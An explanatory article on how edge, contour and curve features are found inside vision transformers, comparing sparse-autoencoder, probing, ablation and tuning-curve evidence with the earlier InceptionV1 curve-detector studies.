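# Boundary and contour features in vision transformers and how they are identified

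## Edges, contours and the inside of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a series of layers to perform a task, such as naming the object in the image or marking which pixels belong to it. Boundary and contour features are properties such as "a line slants upwards here" or "an object ends here" that are represented in the numbers between input and output. The network learns these features during training, so researchers have to find them afterwards. Older convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, contain curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines in one range of orientations. It is less obvious whether transformers contain similar detectors, because the patches follow a fixed grid and most outlines in a photograph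 cross several of them.

### Edge, contour, border, shape, texture

An edge is a local, abrupt change of brightness, colour or texture. A photograph of a tabby cat on a grey sofa contains thousands of edges, because there is one wherever a dark hair lies next to a pale one. A contour is an extended line made of edges that belong together, such as the outline of the cat's left ear, a dark stripe on its flank or a seam in the sofa cover. An object border is the line where an object ends. The cat's border is where the cat stops and the sofa, which continues behind it, comes into view. Some contours, like the stripe, are not object borders, and a border can exist where there is hardly any change of brightness to detect, as when the cat's shaded belly matches the grey of the sofa.

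The silhouette is the region inside the complete outer border, as if the cat were filled in with black ink. It includes the outline of the ears and tail but not the eyes or stripes. Global shape is the arrangement of the parts, such as two triangles on a rounded head and the head on a longer body. A few pen strokes can convey it without a closed outline, but cutting up the outline and shuffling the pieces destroys it. Texture is the fine pattern that repeats over a surface, here the fur. A small square cropped from the flank has texture but no outline, and it may well be enough to guess "cat".

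A network can therefore recognize the cat without using its outline. Experimenters test for this with images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. A network's shape bias is the fraction of these images it classifies by shape, out of those it classifies by either shape or texture. It is also hard to tell which feature a unit responds to, because a single patch on the ear outline contains fur, several edges, a piece of contour and a piece of object border. The unit's activity on that patch doesn't by itself distinguish between them.

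### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design, which takes the transformer, already the dominant network for language, and feeds it image patches in place of words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, divided into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches therefore has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. One learned linear map turns these values into a patch token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. The token also has 768 entries in the base-sized model, but the two sizes need not match, and the large model uses 1,024.

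The layers that follow have no built-in information about where a token came from, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to its place in the grid. Position matters for contours because two slanted pieces only line up if they are in the right places. At the start of training, the embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. The model also receives a class token, which belongs to no patch. This token starts from the same learned value for every image, collects information through the layers, and feeds the classifier at the end.

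Many newer models also have register tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that around 2% of the output tokens in large vision transformers had norms (vector lengths) roughly ten times larger than the rest. These outliers were mostly on plain background and held information about the whole image. A classifier given one outlier token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. The outliers had also lost part of their local information, which matters when mapping contour features over an image. Darcet and colleagues interpret the outliers as redundant patch tokens that the model reuses as working memory. When they added a few registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers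 to a small set of neurons and added registers without retraining. *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the architecture, has four registers in every model.

DINOv2, a model often used in this field, has 14-pixel patches, so it divides a 224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches, giving 256 patch tokens. With one class token and four registers, the total is 261 tokens. Each token is a vector with 768 entries in the base-sized model.

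### Attention, and why outlines need it

Each layer does two things in turn. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a feedforward step (also known as an MLP) then transforms each token separately. Both add their result to the token and leave the old content in place. With h for the tokens and leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

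Each token's running vector is called its residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods. At any depth, the vector equals the input embedding plus everything the attention and feedforward steps have added so far. Researchers can therefore examine what a single component contributed, or subtract it.

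The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 of them in the base-sized model. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, scales the scores, and turns them into weights that add up to one:

A(i,j) = softmax over j of (q(i)·k(j) / √d), output(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j)

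where d is the length of the query. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the query of a patch on the cat's ear scores 2 with its own key, 2 with the key of the next patch along the outline, and 0 with the key of a patch of plain fur. The softmax gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. What the head writes back into the ear patch is then almost entirely a blend of two neighbouring pieces of outline.

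The ear outline might cross five patches. Before the first attention step, each of the five tokens depends only on its own 16 by 16 pixels and its position. Feedforward steps act on one token at a time, so only attention can carry content from one patch to another, and any representation of the outline as a single line depends on it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an early feature that is still limited to single patches. It detects L-shaped corners but stops responding when the same corner falls across several patches.

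A vision transformer can combine information across distant patches starting in its first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far apart in the image the patches connected by attention lie. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. These measurements don't establish that a model joins edges into contours. The class token can collect information about slanted edges in five patches without the network recording that they form one line, and that may be enough to tell cats from cars.

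### How the models learn

The architecture is much the same across the models that researchers study. What differs is the training signal.

| Training | What the model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Predict a human label for the image | the original ViT, DeiT-III |
| Text-supervised | Match an image with its own caption among many captions | CLIP, OpenCLIP |
| Self-distillation | Give matching outputs for different views of one image, with no labels | DINO, DINOv2 |
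| Masked image modelling | Fill in patches that someone has hidden | BEiT, MAE |

None of these training methods gives the model marked outlines to copy, so whatever the models represent about borders is a by-product. BEiT predicts a code for each hidden patch, and MAE predicts its pixels. Masked training in particular might favour contours, since a hidden patch on an ear is easier to fill in if the outline enters on one side and leaves on the other, but that is speculation until someone measures it. In an early trial of masked patch prediction by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a base-sized model reached 79.9% accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark, 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points below supervised pre-training.

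How a vision transformer is trained affects the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found features in CLIP that respond to images of one country, such as Brazilian city views and the Brazilian flag, but found no comparable ones in DINOv2. Finding a contour feature in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model has it.

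### Superposition

Contour features can be hard to find by examining individual neurons, the units of the feedforward layers, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that is active on ear outlines may be equally active on green car paint.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a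 pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers on each neighbour with strength cos 72° ≈ 0.31. This interference does little harm if the neighbours are rarely active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out some of it.

A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A 768-entry token could therefore in principle carry many thousands of features, provided that few are active at once. Rotating the whole residual stream space, and the weights to match, would give an identical model with different coordinates, which is another reason not to expect the 300th entry of a token to mean anything by itself.

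Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy result carries over to large networks. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumption for DINOv2, that each token is a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions. They end by arguing that this assumption is incomplete, because they find the representations partly dense. It has still been useful as a working assumption, mainly because it helps researchers decide what kind of tool to build.

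### The sparse autoencoder

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models, the equations are:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is one token's vector, b is a learned offset, and W_enc scores x against every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Older versions let any number of entries be active and penalise the total size of their scores, which has the side effect of shrinking the scores towards zero.

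A toy example with three-number tokens and four dictionary entries shows how this works. Let the directions be fur (1, 0, 0), slanted line (0, 1, 0), object border (0, 0, 1) and whisker (0.6, 0, 0.8). Let b be zero, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, and set k = 2. A patch on the ear has the token x = (0.1, 2.0, 1.5). The scores are 0.1 for fur, 2.0 for slanted line, 1.5 for border and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.26 for whisker. The patch contains no whisker, but the whisker score is high because the whisker direction lies close to the border direction, another case of interference. TopK drops the whisker and fur scores, leaving z = (0, 2.0, 1.5, 0). The reconstruction is (0, 2.0, 1.5), and the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01.

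Training a real SAE produces numbered directions, and people decide afterwards what each seems to stand for. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues learned 32,000 directions with 8 active per token and recovered more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They used a variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that applies the limit to a whole batch, so a crowded patch can use more directions than a blank one. There is no agreed value for k in vision. In *Prisma* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues needed more than 500 active directions per patch for one CLIP model under the older penalty method. Their TopK versions with 64 or 128 still contained features with mixed meanings.

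In the residual replacement study, raters who did not know which were which, including 16 people from outside the field, judged SAE features more interpretable than neurons in every layer of a supervised ViT. But low reconstruction error does not guarantee interpretable features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible token its own entry, without explaining anything.

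### Four kinds of evidence

When an SAE feature seems to represent object borders, the usual first step is to look at the patches from a large image set that activate it most. This is a quick and easy way to generate hypotheses, but it can mislead. Gao and colleagues discuss a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" got a high score although it was much too broad. In a vision example from Stevens and colleagues, a DINOv2 feature responded to pictures of Brazil that they had picked, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Border features carry the same risk because fur, edge and border can all coincide in one patch, as in the ear patch above.

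Controlled stimuli let an experimenter separately vary properties that occur together in photographs. For example, the experimenter can draw a curve, rotate it in small steps, and plot the feature's activation against the angle to get a tuning curve, or keep the outline fixed and swap the texture. If the activation changes with one property while the others stay constant, there is much stronger evidence for what the feature responds to. These tests don't establish whether the feature behaves the same way in cluttered photographs, or whether anything later in the network depends on it.

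A linear probe starts with a property that the researcher has chosen, such as whether a patch lies on an object border. The researcher freezes the model and trains a linear classifier to predict that property from its activations. Darcet and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each token's position in the patch grid. It predicted the exact position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outlier tokens, so they concluded that the outliers had lost local information.

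Probe scores need a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual controls. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, where it often does surprisingly well. Another is to train it on shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorising. High scores are less convincing when the probe is powerful. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the example that a strong enough probe could, in principle, find objects in the signals of the retina, but no one would conclude that the retina recognises objects. A poor score doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe misses.

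Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations, and the model may not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment on language models in which some property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. Likewise, a probe might read the orientation of a cat's ear outline from the middle layers of a vision transformer with high accuracy, even if the model classifies the image as a cat entirely from the fur. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude that a model uses information because a probe can decode it.

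Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, such as an attention head or an SAE feature, and measures how the output changes. Stevens and colleagues encode a token with the SAE, record the reconstruction error, change one entry of z, decode, add the error back, and run the rest of the model on the result. In the toy case, setting the border entry from 1.5 to 0 gives the reconstruction (0, 2.0, 0). Adding back the error (0.1, 0, 0) gives (0.1, 2.0, 0), which is the original token with only the border part removed. Without the error term, any change in the output might come from the SAE's inaccuracy. With real features such as "sand" or "grass", they could suppress one concept in a segmentation map, which labels the image by region, without changing the rest of the scene.

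Ablation tests whether a component is needed. Activation patching tests something closer to sufficiency by copying an activation from one image into the processing of another and checking whether the output moves towards the output for the first image. Both methods can mislead. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused, because networks often hold the same information in several places and other components may compensate for the loss. Setting an activation to zero can also produce a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which is one reason to substitute a typical value, as the residual replacement study does with the median over the dataset. Finally, an effect found on one task in one model may not hold for others. For example, a border feature that a segmentation decoder depends on may contribute nothing when the same network classifies an image as a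 cat.

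## Curve detectors in the convolutional network InceptionV1

Much of the current practice for testing contour features comes from work on ten neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Each neuron is a sliding filter, so it produces a grid of activations. The ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own range of orientations. They are in an early layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short.

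*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced curve detectors as part of a series of articles in the online journal Distill. Researchers at the time broadly agreed that early layers of vision networks detect edges. They disagreed about whether neurons in later layers track nameable things, such as ears or wheels, or mostly respond to texture and other local patterns that occur with objects. Curves lie somewhere between the agreed and disputed cases. They are also easy to draw, so experimenters can produce as many as they need.

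*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) splits the idea that these neurons detect curves into four claims. The neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that accompanies curves (causality). They respond to curves of many radii, colours and textures (generality). They have no important second function (purity), and together they cover all orientations (family). The series presents seven kinds of evidence for these claims.

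### Optimised images, photographs and drawings

Feature visualisation iteratively adjusts an image's pixels to maximise one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons the result was always a curve, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety among the images. This suggests that the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that occurs alongside them in photographs, because the optimisation favours only what raises the activation. It also makes it unlikely that a neuron responds about equally to curves and to something unrelated. But the method finds only images that produce extreme activations, and a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary activation levels.

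To check what activates neuron 3b:379 at ordinary levels, Cammarata and colleagues sampled dataset examples across its whole activation range. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values, measured before the network sets negatives to zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the expected orientation. Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels separated cleanly by activation level.

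The photographs also provide the least clear evidence in the study. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and most images labelled as curves produce a weak response or none. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. When they weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They suspect that the rest consists of labelling errors and noisy images, and they found faint curves in many images that the labels had missed. Even so, the 55% figure makes a second function more plausible than the optimised images suggest.

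Neuron 3b:379 responded to the curves in the photographs that activated it most, many of which showed clocks. To test whether it was a clock detector, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into the neuron, which gives that activation's contribution to the response. They then turned these contributions back into a picture, which showed that the response came from the curves.

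Synthetic curves avoid the problem of clocks, since a drawn arc has no clock face, fur or background. The researchers varied orientation and curvature, and the best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and filling made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general and counts against explanations based on texture or lighting.

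The researchers also drew angles to test whether the neurons respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. An angle activated a neuron when one of its two sides lined up with the tangent of the expected curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Gradually rounding the corner raised the response further. This suggests that the neurons favour curves, although they respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. The drawings also showed a weakness, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

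### The radial tuning curve

The joint tuning experiment tests whether ten neurons that each respond to some kind of curve detect the same shape at different orientations. Researchers rotate photographs that activate one neuron. As that neuron's activation falls, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rises, and so on around the circle. This is expected if the neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

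The radial tuning curve presents the same kind of test compactly, using drawings. The experimenter draws an arc, such as an arch, and records the activation of every curve neuron, then rotates the arc slightly and records again, continuing through 360 degrees. A full turn is necessary because rotating an arch by 180 degrees turns it into a bowl, whereas a straight line would look the same. Dividing each activation by that neuron's standard deviation over the dataset puts the neurons on a common scale.

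A circular plot shows the result, with the angle giving the orientation of the arc and the distance from the centre giving the activation. A good curve detector appears as a single petal. A second petal on the opposite side means that the neuron also responds to the arc rotated by 180 degrees, for example to a bowl as well as an arch. Curve neurons in 3b do not show second petals, but those in the preceding layer, 3a, show weak ones, which Cammarata and colleagues call echoes.

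Finally, the experimenter checks whether the neurons together respond to curves in every orientation. With ten evenly spaced neurons, the peaks would be 36 degrees apart, and each neuron would need to respond to arcs up to 18 degrees on either side of its peak. The real neurons are less regular, and their plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that 3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps. These neurons support the claim that the layer covers every orientation, but they don't fit the simple picture of one neuron per orientation.

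The test also works for less familiar features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) applied it to neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. This pattern helps identify an object's border when the background is out of focus. Each neuron likewise responds to a limited range of orientations, and together these ranges span 360 degrees.

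### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

Experiments with images can miss a second cause of a neuron's activation if no one tests the right image. Any such cause has to act through the weights into the neuron, so examining those weights provides a separate check. Olah and colleagues found that the 3b curve neurons get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The connection from one early curve neuron to one later curve neuron is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons have similar orientations, the large positive weights form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. If the early neuron has the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative.

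The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve where a longer curve would pass. Suppose five positions along the curve have weight 1 and all other positions have weight −0.2. If an early neuron is active with strength 1 at all five positions, it contributes 5. If only one of the five positions where it is active lies on the curve, it contributes 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The actual grids of weights rotate with the later neuron's orientation, so the same explanation applies to the whole family. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, although they do not understand the role of many small weights.

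Connections to the next layer suggest that the network uses its curve detectors, which doesn't follow from the fact that they detect curves. The neurons that take strong input from them detect things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the connections have the expected layout. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, because a connection doesn't show how much the final classification depends on it. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes an ablation of a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

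The remaining worry is that people can read a plausible story into almost any set of weights. To test their account, the researchers rebuilt the detectors from scratch. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these handmade neurons with the originals on synthetic curves and found that they behaved similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. It is weaker evidence on whether the trained neurons do anything else, since one would most expect the two sets of neurons to agree on drawings of curves.

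Together, these results are strong evidence that curves activate these neurons and that any other strong cause is rare. Olah and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out rare secondary causes. They also found curve detectors in the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but called their evidence that features recur across models anecdotal. They expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months, so it would be hard to study thousands of features in the same way.

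### Gorton's missing curve detectors

The Distill researchers mostly studied individual neurons, and polysemantic neurons were a known obstacle. Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the same network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

Gorton trained the SAEs on activations from the first five layers, using ten positions from each ImageNet training image. Most positions, such as those on plain background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. The SAEs were of the older penalty type and were trained on 5 billion activations. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many entries as the activations had dimensions. To save computation, Gorton used only that layer's branch with 5 by 5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

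Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves in orientations where no neuron did, filling several gaps in the radial plot. Gorton checked them with the same synthetic curves Cammarata and colleagues used, varying orientation and radius. For SAE features more generally, Gorton relied on feature visualisation and on photographs from ten equal intervals of activation, not just the strongest-activating ones.

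The SAE also split neurons with mixed meanings. One neuron responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE divided it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature with the same orientation. This separation is useful for outlines because a general boundary feature could mark the edge of a cat or a car.

The SAE split the double curve neuron 3b:359 into a left curve feature, a right curve feature and a leftover double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose. The rise is better evidence than the fall that the double curve feature was a mixture of the other two, because a stronger penalty tends to shrink activations.

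Through superposition, a layer can represent a curve without having a neuron dedicated to it. The next layer receives weighted sums of neurons, and a combination of two neurons can be more specific than either. In an invented example, neuron P responds with strength 1 to curves at 20 and 200 degrees, while neuron Q responds with strength 1 to the 20-degree curve and to fur. A neuron in the next layer could add their activations, subtract 1 and set negative results to zero. It would output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the 20-degree curve, but 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the 200-degree curve and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for fur. It would therefore detect only the 20-degree curve, except for false alarms when a 200-degree curve and fur occur together. Plots of single neurons in the earlier layer would show a gap at 20 degrees, even though the next layer could easily detect that orientation.

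A follow-up study weakens the idea that there is a fixed number of curve detectors. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a dictionary on 3b to predict the activations for 16 rotations of an image, and their mirror images, from the activations for the upright image. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, as the geometry would suggest, while a line feature also did so after half a turn. Gorton also cites separate evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous range of directions. If so, the number of curve detectors an SAE finds may depend partly on how finely its dictionary divides that range.

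Gorton describes the first study as a very early report and doesn't try to show systematically how common such cases are. There is also less evidence for the curve features than for the curve neurons, because Gorton did not repeat the tests based on weights or build a replacement. Later experiments on all branches of 3b showed that many features are spread over several branches, so an SAE trained on one branch will miss some. Features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch tend to be curve detectors, with up to about 80% of their positive weight there, so the original choice of that branch was reasonable for studying curves.

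### What sliding filters make easier

Convolution makes these methods easier to use. InceptionV1 applies each filter across the whole image, so moving a curve mostly just moves the activation with it. An experimenter can find the position where a curve neuron responds most strongly, then vary the angle without worrying much about where the curve is.

A vision transformer also applies one linear map to all its patches, but that map moves in steps of a whole patch. A quarter circle with a radius of 60 pixels extends across about four 16-pixel patches in each direction. If the curve shifts by 8 pixels, the patch borders cut it in different places, and the contents of every token along the curve change. A tuning test on a transformer therefore has to vary the curve's position relative to the patch grid as well as its angle. Otherwise, an effect of the grid may look like a preference for one orientation.

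A transformer's weights are also harder to interpret. InceptionV1 applies the same 5 by 5 grid of weights to every image, and the curve is visible in it. A transformer computes its attention weights anew for each image, so it has no such fixed grid to inspect. Ordinary convolution doesn't build in rotation, however, so InceptionV1 had to learn separate features for different orientations, just as a transformer would.

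## Line, corner and curve features in the early layers of vision transformers

The linear map that turns each patch into a token is the part of a vision transformer that most resembles a convolutional filter. In a base-sized model with 16-pixel patches, each of the token's 768 entries is a weighted sum of the patch's colour values, so the weights for one entry form a 16 by 16 colour image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among these images. The patterns looked to them like plausible building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch.

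A filter that looks like an edge cannot reliably detect edges on its own, because its response depends on where the edge falls in the patch and which side is brighter. Suppose the filter has weight 1 in the left eight columns of the patch and −1 in the right eight, and the image has brightness 1 to the left of a vertical edge and 0 to the right. Each row contributes 8 to the sum if the edge runs down the middle of the patch, and 8 − 4 = 4 if the edge is four pixels further right. If the edge is at the right border of the patch, each row contributes 8 − 8 = 0, the same as in a blank patch. The edge then lies between two patches and appears only as a difference between their tokens. Swapping light and dark turns the 8 into −8, so a detector that ignores contrast direction also needs a nonlinear step.

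Later layers have to do that work, and their weights are much harder to view as pictures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by a team at Yonsei University, is the broadest study of what these layers represent. It examined features in a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2.

### Making early features readable

The team trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each layer, using all the tokens that each model computes for the ImageNet training images. All three models were base-sized, with 16-pixel patches in the supervised model and CLIP. The researchers tried a range of dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, and kept only SAEs with a fraction of unexplained variance below 0.15:

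‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² < 0.15

For a token of length 10, this allows an error of length up to √0.15 × 10 ≈ 3.9. An SAE can therefore meet the threshold while leaving a faint line signal in the error. Deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed a larger dictionary or more active entries to reach the same accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that deeper layers encode more complex information.

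Researchers usually interpret a vision feature by looking at the whole images that activate it most, but this works badly in early layers, where a feature may be active on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one of 196. If that patch lies on a cat's ear, the feature can look like a cat feature when it may actually respond to a slanted line. The Yonsei team therefore also displayed the patches that activated each feature most strongly. They included class labels and a projection of the feature onto the model's output classes as well, which helped mainly in late layers. The patches revealed consistent patterns in early features that had seemed uninterpretable.

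To compare features with neurons blind, the researchers drew 640 displays per layer at random from both. Each display scored 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it was "maybe" interpretable and 0 if it was not. The 16 outside raters, all students, spent about two hours each. Like the researchers, they scored the early and late layers higher than the middle ones, where features often represented things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

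These ratings measure whether people can see a common pattern in a feature's top patches. People could see one and still misinterpret the feature, because fur and slanted lines may appear together in all of those patches.

### Which features count as lines

The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. That works out at eleven layers in each of the three models. They cross-checked their interpretations and sorted the features into eleven categories, three of which matter most for contours:

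| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved structure inside a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle or rectangle, inside a patch |
| Colour | A consistent colour, an abrupt change of colour, or another colour property |

The remaining categories are texture, semantic, object, background, positional, miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. In the supervised ViT, low-level categories such as colour and line are most common in the early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts become more common with depth. DINOv2 and CLIP follow a similar pattern. The study gives these shares in a chart, without percentages in the text. With 200 features per layer, the measured share of a category whose true share is 10% would typically be off by about two percentage points through sampling alone, so small differences between layers or models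 could be due to chance.

The definitions also make the "line" share a poor measure of how many features represent boundaries or contours. An abrupt change of colour is an edge, but the annotators would put it under "colour". Curves and straight lines both count as "line". There is no category for object borders, a type of feature that other researchers have since described in DINOv2, so a feature active along whole outlines could fall into several categories. The chart is still evidence of a general shift from local patterns to objects.

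One example of the later kind is L5#156 (feature 156 in layer 5, counting layers from 0), which responds to the foreheads of various animals despite large differences in appearance. A single patch of forehead could easily be mistaken for a patch of back or flank, so such a feature needs information from the surrounding patches.

### A corner that has to fit its patch

L0#5, in the first layer of the supervised ViT, is the L-shaped corner detector mentioned earlier. It fails when a patch border splits the corner.

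Suppose a corner has two arms, each six pixels long including the shared pixel, one pointing right and the other down. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the horizontal arm fits only if the shared pixel is in one of the first 11 columns, and the vertical arm only if it is in one of the first 11 rows. The whole corner therefore fits in 121 of 256 positions, or about 47%. If L0#5 responded only to complete corners within a patch, shifting the image by a few pixels could turn its response on or off, and it would miss more than half of such corners at random positions.

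L0#5 doesn't combine neighbouring patches to detect a corner split between them. Other features may do so, and the model doesn't lose the corner, since each patch's token can still carry its own piece. But to detect corners reliably, a vision transformer has to handle these splits, either by combining tokens in later layers or by having several features for differently placed corners. We can't tell from one feature which of these the model does.

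The early layers also contain features that respond to position. To find them, the researchers computed the mutual information between a feature's activity and patch position, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the feature is active. A feature that responds equally often everywhere scores 0, while one that is active on all 14 patches of a single row and nowhere else scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms, well above the study's cutoff of 0.05. Early position features tend to respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and deeper ones to vaguer areas. Together they cover the whole image, but this doesn't show that the network uses them to line up pieces of a contour.

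### Testing curves with drawings

The researchers found candidate curve features during the annotation. For these, in addition to looking at patches, they drew images with a curve in each patch and varied the angle and curvature. They used these images to reproduce the radial tuning curve from the InceptionV1 work, which plots a feature's activation against the orientation of a drawn arc.

Every point on their plot is the result of two maximum operations. For each image, the researchers took the feature's highest activation over all patches. For each angle, they then took the highest of these values over all images with that angle:

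R(angle) = max over images with that angle ( max over patches ( activation ) )

Each curve feature in what the researchers call the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a specific angle, and together the features covered the full circle. The researchers say this indicates a form of rotational equivariance, meaning that rotating the curve shifts the response from one feature to another in an orderly way.

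Taking the maximum over patches and curvatures can make the result look more reliable than it is. Suppose feature A has activation 5 for curves at 40 degrees on every patch and at every curvature, while feature B has activation 5 for curves at 40 degrees on only one patch and at one curvature, and 0 otherwise. The plot would show 5 at 40 degrees for both. It can't show whether a feature responds across the image or only where the grid and position embedding happen to suit it. It also hides how much the response depends on curvature, which Cammarata and colleagues plotted for the InceptionV1 neurons.

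Because the plot shows the maximum over patches and curvatures, a low value at some angle means that no patch in any drawing at that angle produced a high activation. A narrow peak is therefore good evidence that the feature is selective for orientation, at least among these drawings. An average could have hidden a few strong responses at angles outside the peak.

The curves also differ in scale from those in the earlier work. Across a 16-pixel patch, a curve with the 60-pixel radius that suits the InceptionV1 neurons departs from a straight line by only 60 − √(60² − 8²) ≈ 0.5 pixels, which is hardly visible. With a radius of 16 pixels, the departure is about 2.1 pixels. So a curve that fits inside one patch and still looks curved has to be much tighter than the curves InceptionV1 detects. The tuning test is evidence that the model has features for small curves within patches. These drawings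 don't test whether it also has features for a gentle outline that crosses four or five patches.

### Less evidence than for InceptionV1

The transformer features have had far fewer tests than the InceptionV1 neurons:

| Evidence | InceptionV1 curve neurons | Curve features in the supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to activate the unit | Always showed curves | No test |
| Photographs | Examples from the whole activation range, over 800 with labels | Mainly the strongest patches |
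| Drawn curves | Varied orientation, curvature, colour and filling | Varied orientation and curvature, with one maximum per angle |
| Drawn angles | Partial response | No test |
| Rotated photographs | Response passed from neuron to neuron | No test |
| Incoming connections | Weights show the layout of a curve | Gradients show which features contribute |
| Outgoing connections | Lead to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Example of a simpler curve feeding a more complex one |
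| Detector rebuilt by hand | Similar behaviour on drawn curves | No test |

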